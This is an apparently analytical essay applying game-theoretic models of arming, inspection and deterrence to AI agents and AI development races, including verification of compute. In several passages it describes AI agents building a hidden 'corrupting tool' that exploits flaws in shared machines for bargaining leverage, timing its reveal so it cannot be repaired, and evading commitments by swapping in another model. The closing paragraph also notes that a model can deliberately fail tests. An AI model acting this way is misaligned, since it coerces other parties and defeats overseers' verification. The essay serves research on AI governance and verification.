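An unarmed small power refuses inspectors because proving that it is unarmed would raise the chance of attack from 40% to 50%. An armed one also refuses, because if it showed its weapons, the big power would think it was crazy and attack whenever $a$ was above −2, which is 60% of the time. Baliga and Sjöström argue that this suspicion is reasonable, because a crazy small power has more to gain from keeping its weapons in peacetime and so would be more eager to show them if that prevented an attack. Because the suspicion also keeps armed powers from showing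 their weapons, a refusal to admit inspectors doesn't reveal that a small power is unarmed.

Both outcomes are equilibria of the same game. When every small power tries to arm, having weapons is not evidence of craziness, so a small power that has them can safely reveal them.

### Who gains from the doubt

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the small power is armed** | 80% | 35% |
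| **Chance of attack** | 22% | 40% |
| **Big power's payoff if a dove** | −2.4 | −1.5 |
| **Big power's payoff if *a* = 2** | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| **Big power's payoff if *a* = 8** | 0 | 4.5 |
| **Normal small power's payoff** | −5.3 | −6.0 |

With these numbers, every type of big power prefers ambiguity. An inspection would not change what hawks and doves decide, so they care only about facing fewer weapons. Opportunists would like to know whether their opponent is armed, but the drop in arming is worth more to them than the information.

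Although ambiguity holds arming down, it makes attacks almost twice as common, partly because opportunists with $a$ above 2 attack small powers that turn out to be armed. Inspection would have deterred these attacks. But doubt also deters opportunists with $a$ below 2 from attacking unarmed small powers. In this example, the mistaken attacks harm the small power more than this deterrence helps it, so it would prefer disclosure. If it lost only 10.5 from an attack when unarmed and 0.5 when armed, the mistakes would do it less harm and a normal small power would prefer ambiguity as well.

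The cost of weapons also matters. If an attempt costs less than about 1.8, a normal small power always tries to arm, with or without inspections. Between about 1.8 and 2.8, ambiguity reduces arming, but too little to satisfy every opportunist. Between 2.8 and 3.6, every type of big power prefers ambiguity. Above 3.6, inspection alone can keep normal small powers from arming, since the big power could assume that any armed opponent was crazy. Baliga and Sjöström accept the usual case for inspections when weapons are this expensive.

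When big powers disagree about inspections, they can say so before the small power decides whether to arm. If an attempt to arm costs 2.4, there is a third equilibrium in which a big power with $a$ between about 1.6 and 5.0 demands inspections, and the small power then tries to arm and admits inspectors if it succeeds. All other big powers send a conciliatory message, after which a normal small power tries to arm only 78% of the time and never admits inspectors. Hawks send the same message as doves because they will attack anyway and would rather find the small power unarmed. If hawks were too common, the small power would not trust the message and this equilibrium would not exist.

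Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and in both periods Saddam Hussein appears to have encouraged doubt about whether it had them. When he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, he refused to dispel the doubt because he thought that doing so would embolden his enemies. One of his commanders called the policy "deterrence by doubt", but it did not deter the United States from invading in 2003. The episode supports the model's account of why an unarmed state would refuse to prove that it is unarmed, but it cannot show whether Iraq would have rearmed if it could not have hidden that it was unarmed.

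Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, ask why, if ambiguity is useful, 190 countries had signed up to inspections under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and only four were outside it. In their model, the big power can pay the small one to give up its weapons verifiably, an option that Baliga and Sjöström leave out. With that option, ambiguity is best for both sides only under limited conditions, and in most cases inspections are more likely to bring peace without weapons. The big power is also more willing to pay when it can check whether the small one has armed, because it is less likely to waste the money.

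Their model differs in other ways, since attempts to arm always succeed and a normal small power's weapons do not threaten the big power. But the objection is serious for AI agents, which could easily pay each other. It may also be a reason for caution, because payments for verified disarmament can reward an agent for having something to give up, much as the half-unit rule rewards it for verified harm.

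### If the code is readable

The ambiguity in Baliga and Sjöström's account depends on two things that decision transparency could change. The small power cannot prove that its intentions are harmless, and the big power cannot promise to leave an unarmed opponent alone. Baliga and Sjöström describe going without inspections as a substitute for that promise, because a big power that doesn't know whether its opponent is armed will sometimes spare an unarmed one.

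If the big power can read the small power's goals and see that it is normal, an armed small power can show its weapons without looking crazy, and only big powers with $a$ above 8 will attack it. This brings back unraveling, because the big power can infer that a small power that shows no weapons has none. Doubt about whether it is armed no longer protects an unarmed small power, and a successful attempt to arm cuts the chance of attack from 50% to 10%. A normal small power therefore always tries to arm, and would do so at any cost up to 5.6. When its goals were hidden, suspicion could deter it from arming at a cost of 3.6.

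Reading the big power's code has the opposite effect. Suppose that before the small power decides whether to arm, the big power can adopt a visible, permanent rule never to attack an opponent that inspectors have found unarmed. A normal small power is then safe without weapons, so it has no reason to spend 3.2 on them. With these numbers, even a crazy small power would rather stay unarmed and safe than arm and risk an attack.

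Most big powers would want to adopt the rule. A small power would expect any big power without it to attack, and would try to arm. Attacking a small power that is armed 80% of the time is worth only $a - 8$, so the 90% of big powers with $a$ below 8 do better by adopting the rule and facing no weapons. The remaining 10% would attack anyway, and small powers would arm only against them.

If both agents can read each other's code, the big power's rule matters more than the small power's intentions, because a normal small power that is already safe gains nothing by arming. But the rule works only if the big power can verify that the small power is unarmed, which requires transparency about capabilities as well as code. The big power must also be unable to replace the rule later.

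Such a rule would not help if the small power wanted weapons to get better terms. In Baliga and Sjöström's game there is nothing to bargain over, so arms have only defensive value. The agent that built the corrupting tool in the cluster did not fear an attack, so a promise not to attack would not have stopped it. To remove the incentive to build the tool, the other agent would need a rule for responding to threats.

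Agents may also lose more than states do by preserving doubt. A state can trade with its neighbours without letting them inspect its laboratories, but an agent that keeps its code private gives up the cooperation that a program equilibrium would make possible.

### Races to build a dangerous technology

Knowing a rival's strength can also encourage risk-taking even when no one is making threats. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams race to build the first powerful AI system and can improve their chances by cutting back on safety. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which ranges from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score wins, and its project ends in disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Suppose there are two teams, their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2, and each thinks a rival's success would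 be as bad as a disaster. The risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, a third if each knows only its own, and five-twelfths if each knows both. The risk is highest in the last case because the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which happens less often. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that the team with the highest score doesn't always win. It finds that knowing both capabilities is then safer than knowing only one's own, unless small leads nearly decide the race, and that knowing neither is never riskier than knowing only one's own.

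Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two races from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was slightly behind and gave new priority to its own delayed satellite project. In the missile race, Soviet leaders boasted about an arsenal that outsiders could not check. The United States, believing itself far behind, built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Secrecy prevented neither race, and it made the American missile buildup larger than the facts justified.

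In both models, chance sets each team's capability, so information changes how much risk the teams take but not how much capability they acquire. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), by contrast, two AI firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms can sometimes keep to a safe pace because each expects that speeding up would make the other start racing. Hidden progress weakens this restraint. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and new models stay secret for six months, a firm that cheats can build a lead worth three months of top-speed work before its rival notices. Secrecy encourages building in this model because a firm can profit from a more capable system without proving anything to its rival. Fudenberg and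 Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting an outside evaluator.

Faster detection is not always better, though. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops development cannot restart, and each firm suspects that the other may never stop. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, stopping first is unattractive and they may race until a disaster occurs. If they learn faster, a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow sooner, but each firm also has more reason to wait for the other to stop first.

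## Whether arming is seen in time to be answered

A side that inspects a finished arsenal can do little except offer better terms. If it sees the arsenal while the other side is still building it, it can also threaten to attack before the work is done. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make, so this threat can deter states from making them. They conclude that peace prevails when the decision to arm is perfectly transparent.

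Their model has a builder, which decides whether to arm, and a watcher. If the builder arms, the watcher gets a warning with probability $p$, and there are no false alarms. The watcher then makes an offer or launches a preventive war, which stops the arms from arriving. If it doesn't attack, a builder that has armed gets better terms in the next period. Let $G$ be the builder's gain from those terms, which is also the watcher's loss. Arming costs $k$, and a preventive war destroys $C$. Three conditions decide what happens:

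$$G \leq k, \qquad G \leq C, \qquad (1-p)\,G \leq k.$$

If $G \leq k$, the builder stays unarmed because arms would cost at least as much as they bring in. If $k < G \leq C$, the builder arms openly because the watcher would lose at least as much by fighting as by facing a stronger opponent. If $G$ exceeds both $k$ and $C$, the watcher attacks whenever it gets a warning, so the builder can gain from arming only if the watcher doesn't notice. The builder then stays unarmed if $(1-p)G \leq k$, that is, if the chance of a warning, $p$, is at least $1 - k/G$.

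Suppose preventive war costs 0.2 and arming costs 0.05. A builder that could gain 0.4 from arming stays unarmed if the chance of a warning is at least 0.875. But a builder that could gain only 0.15 arms even under perfect transparency, because the gain is too small to justify a preventive war. After the cost of arming, it comes out 0.1 ahead.

If the gain is 0.4 and warnings are less reliable than 0.875, both sides have to be unpredictable. Debs and Monteiro's formulas give these results:

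| Chance of a warning | Chance that the builder arms | Chance of preventive war | Share of wars against a builder that wasn't arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| **50%** | 67% | 83% | 30% |
| **80%** | 83% | 79% | 8% |
| **87.5% or more** | 0% | 0% | – |

Better monitoring makes arming more common up to a threshold, beyond which arming stops. As warnings become more reliable, the lack of a warning becomes more reassuring, so the watcher attacks less often when it gets none. Arming then becomes more attractive, and builders do it more often until the watcher is suspicious again. In each of the first three rows, war and arming together waste 0.2, and the watcher bears the whole loss. Raising the chance of a warning from zero to 80% therefore helps neither side, but raising it slightly further saves the whole 0.2.

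### Arming in small steps

A builder that could gain 0.4 all at once might try to gain it in small steps instead. Schelling described intrusions that begin "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and grow too gradually to notice. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the method's name to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed to have sliced away his rivals' parties like salami.

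Whether a builder can arm in small steps without provoking a war depends partly on how far ahead the watcher looks. Suppose the builder can take two visible steps, each of which shifts 0.15 from the watcher to the builder. At either step, the watcher can start a war in which it loses 0.2 but blocks that step and any later one. If it judges each step separately, it never fights, because 0.15 is less than 0.2, and the builder gains 0.3. But a watcher that looks ahead knows it won't fight over the second step, so if it allows the first, it will lose 0.3 in total. It would rather fight at once, and the builder, knowing this, doesn't take the first step.

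With three such steps available, the builder can take one. The watcher lets it pass because the builder won't dare to take another when two remain. A far-sighted watcher in this example never gives up more than the 0.2 that a war would destroy, however many steps there are.

That limit disappears if each step makes the next one harder to stop. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies two states dividing territory that also adds to their military strength. Each year one state demands a new division, and the other concedes or fights. If strength changes smoothly with territory, the first state can always make a demand small enough that the other prefers to concede, so they never go to war.

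The outcome can still be disastrous for the state that concedes. In Fearon's earlier example of preventive war, states discount the future by a tenth each year and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 1. With those numbers, suppose each state starts with half the territory. If the odds of winning a war equal the square of the ratio of their territories, the demanding state first takes about half a percentage point a year and ends up with everything. If the odds equal the square root of that ratio, it stops at about 71% of the territory. The cluster's processor hours could work like this territory if an agent that wins more of them tonight can use them to build better tools for tomorrow's talks.

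Krainin (2015) finds that even relatively slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models one state that can develop nuclear weapons and another that imperfectly observes its progress. Unless they make a deal, the observer waits to attack until success seems imminent. Chance then determines whether it discovers the progress in time, so the weapons sometimes take it by surprise, and it sometimes attacks by mistake.

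The watcher could instead offer the builder concessions to stop. Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear program are most likely when the program is rudimentary or when the other side believes it is close to success. A late deal has to offer the builder more, and a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep building. In the repeated version of Debs and Monteiro's model, the watcher must keep making concessions in return for restraint, but the larger they are, the more attractive it becomes to attack and stop making them for a while. These deals can fail even when both sides are very patient.

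### Programs that arm only if the other arms

An agent can also respond to the other side's arming by arming itself. In the earlier example of purely destructive capacity, two unarmed sides get 50 each and two armed sides get 47.5 each. If only one side arms, it gets 52.5 and the other gets 45. If each side could always see the other start to arm and match it before the talks ended, the side that armed first would get 47.5 instead of 50, so neither would start.

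When talks have a deadline, other agents may notice the arming too late to match it. If the corrupting tool takes an hour to build and the cluster's talks end at midnight, an agent that starts at eleven will have the tool just in time. An agent that notices at five past eleven and starts building its own won't finish until after the talks end.

Programs that read each other can close this gap, because they respond to each other's code before either side arms. Each agent could submit a program that arms unless it can prove that the other will stay unarmed. This adapts the proof-based program that Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). Two copies stay unarmed, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate, and each side gets 50. If one side switches to a program that arms, the other side's program finds no proof and arms too, so the side that switched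 gets 47.5.

Against Oesterheld's simulation-based program, a side that always arms averages 47.5 + 5ε, where ε is the chance that the program stays unarmed without checking. This average is less than 50 if ε is below one-half. As before, two programs that always arm also form an equilibrium.

Agents can still have reason to stay unarmed if they sometimes misread each other's programs. Suppose an agent has probability $d$ of recognising a program that will arm, and otherwise mistakes it for a harmless one and stays unarmed. Arming then earns $52.5 - 5d$ on average, which is less than staying unarmed earns if $d$ is above one-half. The 52.5 figure holds only if the armed side can prove its capacity once the talks begin. Purely destructive capacity is therefore most tempting when agents can hide it while they build it and prove they have it afterwards.

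Agents may still struggle to understand what they read. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma received each other's source code. Analysing that code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

Even if the agents understand each other's programs, they must commit to them before anyone arms, and each must be able to verify that the other stays unarmed. If side 1 already has the tool, for instance, it cannot recover the 2.5 it spent. If it keeps the tool, side 2 arms and the two threats cancel out, and if it destroys the tool, side 2 stays unarmed. Side 1 ends up with 47.5 either way, so side 2's program gives it no reason to destroy the tool, and any chance that side 2 will fail to arm in response is a reason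 to keep it.

Destructive capacity is harder to deter when it also has peaceful uses. Suppose the same software also finds faults in the owner's machines, which saves the owner 4. Two armed sides then get 51.5 each, more than they would get unarmed, so a program that only matches the other's arming doesn't deter either side from arming. Both sides acquire the means to harm each other, and would suffer for it if talks failed. A harsher program could punish possession of the software, but that would also punish useful work.

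Side 1 might also want the tool for its dealings with a third agent that has submitted no program. If the tool earned it 3 there, side 1 would get 50.5 even after side 2 matched it. Side 2 would have to arm against a tool that side 1 had acquired for dealing with the third agent, and a fourth agent might then feel it had to match side 2.

Finally, a program binds only the agent that runs it. One company could show the other a restrained agent and replace it at the last minute, after the other company had passed up its chance to arm. Or the agent could leave the arming to a newly trained model that its program doesn't cover. The Center on Long-Term Risk's suggestion of a jointly built successor would help only if neither party could build another successor in private.

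### Arms kept for deterrence

Without a reliable way to bind each other, two sides may keep the peace by staying armed. In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell (1993) models two states that repeatedly divide their resources between military power and things they value for their own sake, and decide whether to attack. He shows the conditions under which an equilibrium exists where neither attacks. In that equilibrium, military spending protects each state from the other, and no bargain depends on it.

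Arms in Powell's model do not accumulate from one period to the next. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, compares them to soldiers whom a state employs for a year, and builds a model in which weapons last. In the simplest version, each state can build one unit per period, and an attacker wins if it has at least $m$ times as many units as the defender. If the states are patient enough and value conquest enough, they build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If each has $a$ units, this requires

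$$a + 1 < ma, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a > \frac{1}{m-1}.$$

If an attacker needs 1.5 times as many units as the defender, both states stop at three. With two each, a state that secretly built a third would have enough to attack, but with three each, a fourth would not be enough. If a state could build four units before the other reacted, they would stop at nine each, because with eight each the extra four would be enough. Fearon likewise finds that states arm more heavily when they are worse at noticing an attempt to break out. Quick detection therefore reduces the arms needed for deterrence, whereas in the earlier examples the ability to prove a threat increased the arms each side wanted for bargaining.

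Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models both motives for arming, deterring attack and getting better terms. Garfinkel and Syropoulos credit the paper with bringing the two together. As in Powell's model, states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack, but their arms also influence how they resolve disputes. Two sides could agree to give up the arms they hold only to get better terms, but if they cut below the level that deters a surprise attack, one of them could gain by breaking the agreement. Early warning lowers that level but doesn't remove the temptation to arm for better terms.

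In Fearon's 2011 model, weapons that favour attackers raise the level of arms each state needs. If an advantage of 1.1 to one is enough to win, each state needs 11 units even when the other responds after one period. But Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends the 2018 model and argues that a greater advantage for attackers can improve outcomes.

### How early a rival could notice AI progress

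In Debs and Monteiro's model, deterrence requires detecting arming with probability at least $1 - k/G$, so arming is hard to deter when $k$ is small relative to $G$. If copying a capability takes a hundredth of what the agent would gain from it, the watcher must detect 99% of attempts. Fast arming is also harder to detect. If inspectors visit every eight weeks and the builder doesn't know when the next visit is due, they would catch a seven-week project 87.5% of the time, just enough to deter it in the earlier example, but a one-week project only 12.5% of the time.

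For AI, both cost and speed depend on how developers produce the new capability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that large training runs might be relatively easy for a rival state to sabotage. If a small amount of further training on an existing model were enough to produce the capability, states might get very little early warning. An observer monitoring the largest data centres could therefore be very likely to detect a large training run but very unlikely to detect this further training. Deterrence also requires clear limits that a state can monitor, such as a ban on training models beyond some level of skill at cyberattacks, and the ability and will to act when someone crosses them.

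*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more confident that rivals could respond. It argues that states can already threaten any project that seeks an AI-enabled strategic monopoly, a situation it calls MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction). They could begin with espionage, then have insiders tamper with the training data or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished system performs worse than expected. As a last resort, they could attack the data centres. Burying them deep underground would raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

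If sabotage harmed the watcher less than war, it would deter smaller steps towards arming, but it could also cause more conflict when detection is poor. In the earlier example, a gain of 0.15 was too small to fight over because war meant a loss of 0.2. If the watcher could stop the project at a loss of 0.1, the builder would stay unarmed as long as the chance of a warning was at least two-thirds. But if the chance was only one-half, the builder would arm 80% of the time and the watcher would attack 60% of the time, whereas with war as its only option the watcher would have left the builder alone.

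The milder ways of stopping an AI project may not keep working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently, although mutual deterrence would at least slow both sides. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, a rival that would lose more by responding will tolerate larger steps. If the rival would lose 0.5 by stopping the project, even the builder that stood to gain 0.4 could proceed openly.

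Fear of a shared disaster may not restrain developers either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to build artificial general intelligence with a nuclear standoff. In its nuclear formula, if a first strike has an even chance of success, the prize needed to justify it rises by one unit for each extra unit of damage from retaliation. In its model of the AI race, the size of the disaster makes no difference, because a developer that waits will suffer it anyway if its rival's system goes wrong. A credible threat of sabotage would give that developer a separate reason to wait.

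Early detection can also provoke an attack on a state that meant no harm. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is close to building powerful AI and wants to convince a rival that it would not use the resulting advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The rival has to decide whether to attack before it can see how the state will behave. Detecting the project earlier wouldn't be enough to show the rival what the state will do. The rival might be able to tell by reading a rule that governs the finished system, if the state could not replace the system later.

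A state also cannot simply make its project easy to see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that deterrence by sabotage requires security strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to follow and disrupt each other's progress.

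## Whether capability can be verified without exposing weaknesses

An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control agreements. Debs and Monteiro took the chance of detecting arming as given. But a state can usually raise that chance as far as its rival wants by letting inspectors in, so difficulty detecting arms cannot by itself explain why states fail to limit them.

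Coe and Vaynman's model also has a builder, which can try to arm, and a watcher. If the builder admits inspectors, the watcher is more likely to catch it arming, but what the inspectors learn may also help the watcher in a conflict. A conflict here means a war or any other costly response, such as arming to match. Under an agreement, the builder stays unarmed and gets better terms in return.

Let $T$ be the value of everything the two sides will divide over time. If a conflict starts while inspectors have access, the watcher gets $M$ and the builder gets $P$. The builder would get $N$ from a conflict if it had already armed, and $C$ if it were unarmed but had kept inspectors out. An attempt to arm reduces the builder's payoff by $k$ and succeeds within a year with probability $\lambda$. If it hasn't succeeded by then, the watcher detects it with probability $\tau$. Both sides value a payoff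 next year at $\delta$ times the same payoff this year.

The watcher needs enough transparency to deter cheating. If it would respond to cheating by starting a conflict, this requires

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,(T - M - P) \;\geq\; \delta\lambda\,(N - P) - k.$$

The right-hand side is the builder's expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the largest reward the watcher can offer for honesty, weighted by the chance that the builder loses it.

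The builder needs security against the watcher, which requires

$$M + \Big[\lambda N + (1-\lambda)\,C - \frac{k}{\delta}\Big] \;\leq\; T.$$

The watcher won't accept less than $M$, because it could get that much by using what the inspectors learned. The builder won't accept less than the amount in brackets, because it could get that much by expelling the inspectors and trying to arm. If the two amounts add up to more than $T$, one side will break the agreement.

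Suppose $T$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 0.9. Without inspections, a conflict would give the watcher 6 and the builder 3, or 7 if the builder had armed. An attempt to arm costs 0.2 and has a one-in-five chance of success each year. The watcher's own spies detect 20% of attempts, and inspections can raise that figure. The result depends on how much each extra ten percentage points of detection would shift from the builder to the watcher in a conflict:

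| Shift per ten points of detection | Least detection the watcher needs | Most detection the builder can allow |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 47% | 100% |
| **0.05** | 51% | 100% |
| **0.10** | 56% | 62% |
| **0.15** | 64% | 48% |

In the last row, no level of monitoring satisfies both sides, so they cannot agree. In the first row, monitoring reveals nothing useful in a fight, and Coe and Vaynman prove that some imperfect level of monitoring will then always support an agreement, however tempting it is to arm. The obstacle is therefore the same one that kept inspectors out in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, where country 1 could not promise not to exploit the weak point. In theory, conditional disclosure would remove this obstacle.

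Without an agreement, the builder in this model keeps inspectors out even though everyone knows it is arming. Coe and Vaynman explain in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it does this to protect its position in a conflict, not to hide its arming. Once it has armed, it has a strong incentive to prove its new power and demand better terms. They also assume that a state would reveal any other information that helps it, with or without inspectors. If this is right, agents would prove their threats anyway, and inspections would mainly reveal what an agent would rather keep to itself.

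### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States couldn't confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Thorough inspections would have had to cover Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office protected him, while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to Saddam's security.

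This account competes with the common view that Saddam wanted to keep his enemies in doubt about his weapons in order to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject that view, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz. Inspectors who could keep secrets would have helped if Saddam feared a coup, but not if he wanted to preserve the doubt.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies could check the naval limits without inspections. Limits on aircraft were harder to check because a factory that made commercial planes could switch to bombers. Inspections could have worked, as they had in Germany after the First World War, but Britain opposed them. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't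 know. Britain also worried that if France saw how little Britain had, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited similar weapons in the 1970s, after satellites had made them easier to count. But satellites could not reliably track smaller missiles on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The negotiators eventually found a narrower method for one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. This helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

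The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The evidence that the trade-off blocked agreement is good for Britain, whose officials wrote down their reasons. It is less clear for the 1987 treaty. Soviet leaders came to see inspections as safe partly because they decided their generals were hiding incompetence rather than vital secrets. But leaders who already want an agreement may see less risk in inspections, so the Soviet leaders' willingness to agree may have shaped their view of the risk as well as resulted from it.

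How much inspectors learn by accident also depends on the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that separates two properties: how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply a technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. A missile silo is easy to recognise, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to look closely, and the plant around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. An agreement needs a higher level of detection when military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and each inspection does more damage when the technology is deeply integrated. Nuclear fuel plants are hard to distinguish from weapons plants, but states still admit inspectors because the plants reveal little about the rest of their forces.

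For verification, Daley places large AI computing clusters between silos and fermenters. The clusters are easy to find because they are big, use a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers. But the same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, so measuring its workload could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

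### Threats that lose their force when shown

In 1862, during the American Civil War, the Union commander John Wilder refused to surrender the town of Munfordville because he suspected the Confederates of bluffing. They let him ride along their lines and count their guns, and he surrendered. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, uses this story to show that armies can sometimes prove their strength while giving up almost nothing, since an army of 24,000 is just as dangerous after the enemy has counted it. Lindsey asks why armies so often keep their strength secret instead.

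In Lindsey's model, one side has a plan of attack that everyone knows about and another that only it can assess. If the side is strong, its secret plan is better than the known one, and if it is weak, the secret plan is worse. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.04. The side's chances of winning depend on which plan its opponent guards against:

| | Opponent guards against known plan | Opponent guards against secret plan |
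|---|---|---|
| **Strong side uses secret plan** | 62.5% | 50% |
| **Weak side uses known plan** | 40% | 50% |

If the side reveals its strength, the opponent prepares for the right plan and they settle, with the side getting 0.5 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. If it reveals nothing and the opponent guards against the known plan 60% of the time, a strong side wins 57.5% of wars. That is worth 0.535 after subtracting the losses from fighting, so a strong side prefers to keep its secret and fight. A weak side gets 0.4 whether it fights or admits its weakness, so it can fight just often enough to keep the opponent unsure which plan to guard against. If 5% of sides are strong, 80% are weak and the rest have two equally good plans, they go to war about 11% of the time.

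They do so even though either could have revealed everything for free. Unraveling fails because silence no longer signals weakness. The Allies had this kind of secret in 1944, when they built floating harbours that let them supply an army on the beaches of Normandy. Germany might have made concessions if it had known about the harbours, but it would also have moved its defences.

Some capacities stop working once the other side understands them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives the example of reported American efforts to disable North Korean missiles electronically. If North Korea learned which flaws the Americans were exploiting, it could fix them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret. When a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the United States took years to recover part of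 that ability.

Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* finds that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they may be able to duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. A state can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union know that its stealth aircraft were real but apparently fed it false technical information. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) recommends something similar for naval missiles. A state could prove that it can hit ships at a certain range while keeping the missile's design secret.

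Transparency therefore favors capacity that stays effective after the other side has inspected it and adapted. Suppose a purely destructive capacity loses half its force this way. Under the half-unit rule, each unit then brings its owner a quarter of a unit. With the costs used earlier, a side builds 5 units instead of 10, and its net gain falls from 2.5 to about 0.6. If the capacity loses all its force, it brings its owner nothing, and compulsory inspection would in effect disarm that side.

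The corrupting tool in the cluster may be a fragile capacity of this kind. If it exploits a flaw in the shared machines, the first agent can't demonstrate it without alerting the second agent, which may repair the flaw. But the first agent could wait until five minutes to midnight, when there is no time for repairs. It could also reveal one flaw to prove that it is good at finding them. The second agent can repair that flaw, but not others the first agent might find later. Transparency gives agents more reason to invest in a general skill at finding flaws than in a stock of secret flaws that they can each use only once.

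### What inspectors can check about an AI system

Outsiders can see large amounts of computing power more easily than small amounts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre must be to escape notice. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In the analysis the paper relies on, a program that classifies satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. A site with 100 of these chips fits inside a shipping container.

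Sales records can help verify capability. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million may be impossible to trace, and conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips at known sites are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. States could start using whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the methods that use chips and devices until researchers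 make substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a cluster's traffic in a way both sides can trust. Someone would still have to check that the recordings match what the owner declared and that the work complied with the rules.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. Inspectors could then examine a data centre closely without learning much about anything else, which would reduce the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

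Computing power is only a rough guide to what a system can do. Daley points out that better algorithms can produce a more capable model from a training run that stays within an agreed limit, and that some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without further training. Inspectors therefore also need to test the models themselves.

A test can show that a model has a capability, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, but it cannot show that a model lacks a property it might be hiding. A model that deliberately fails a test can leave the same record as one that could not have passed.

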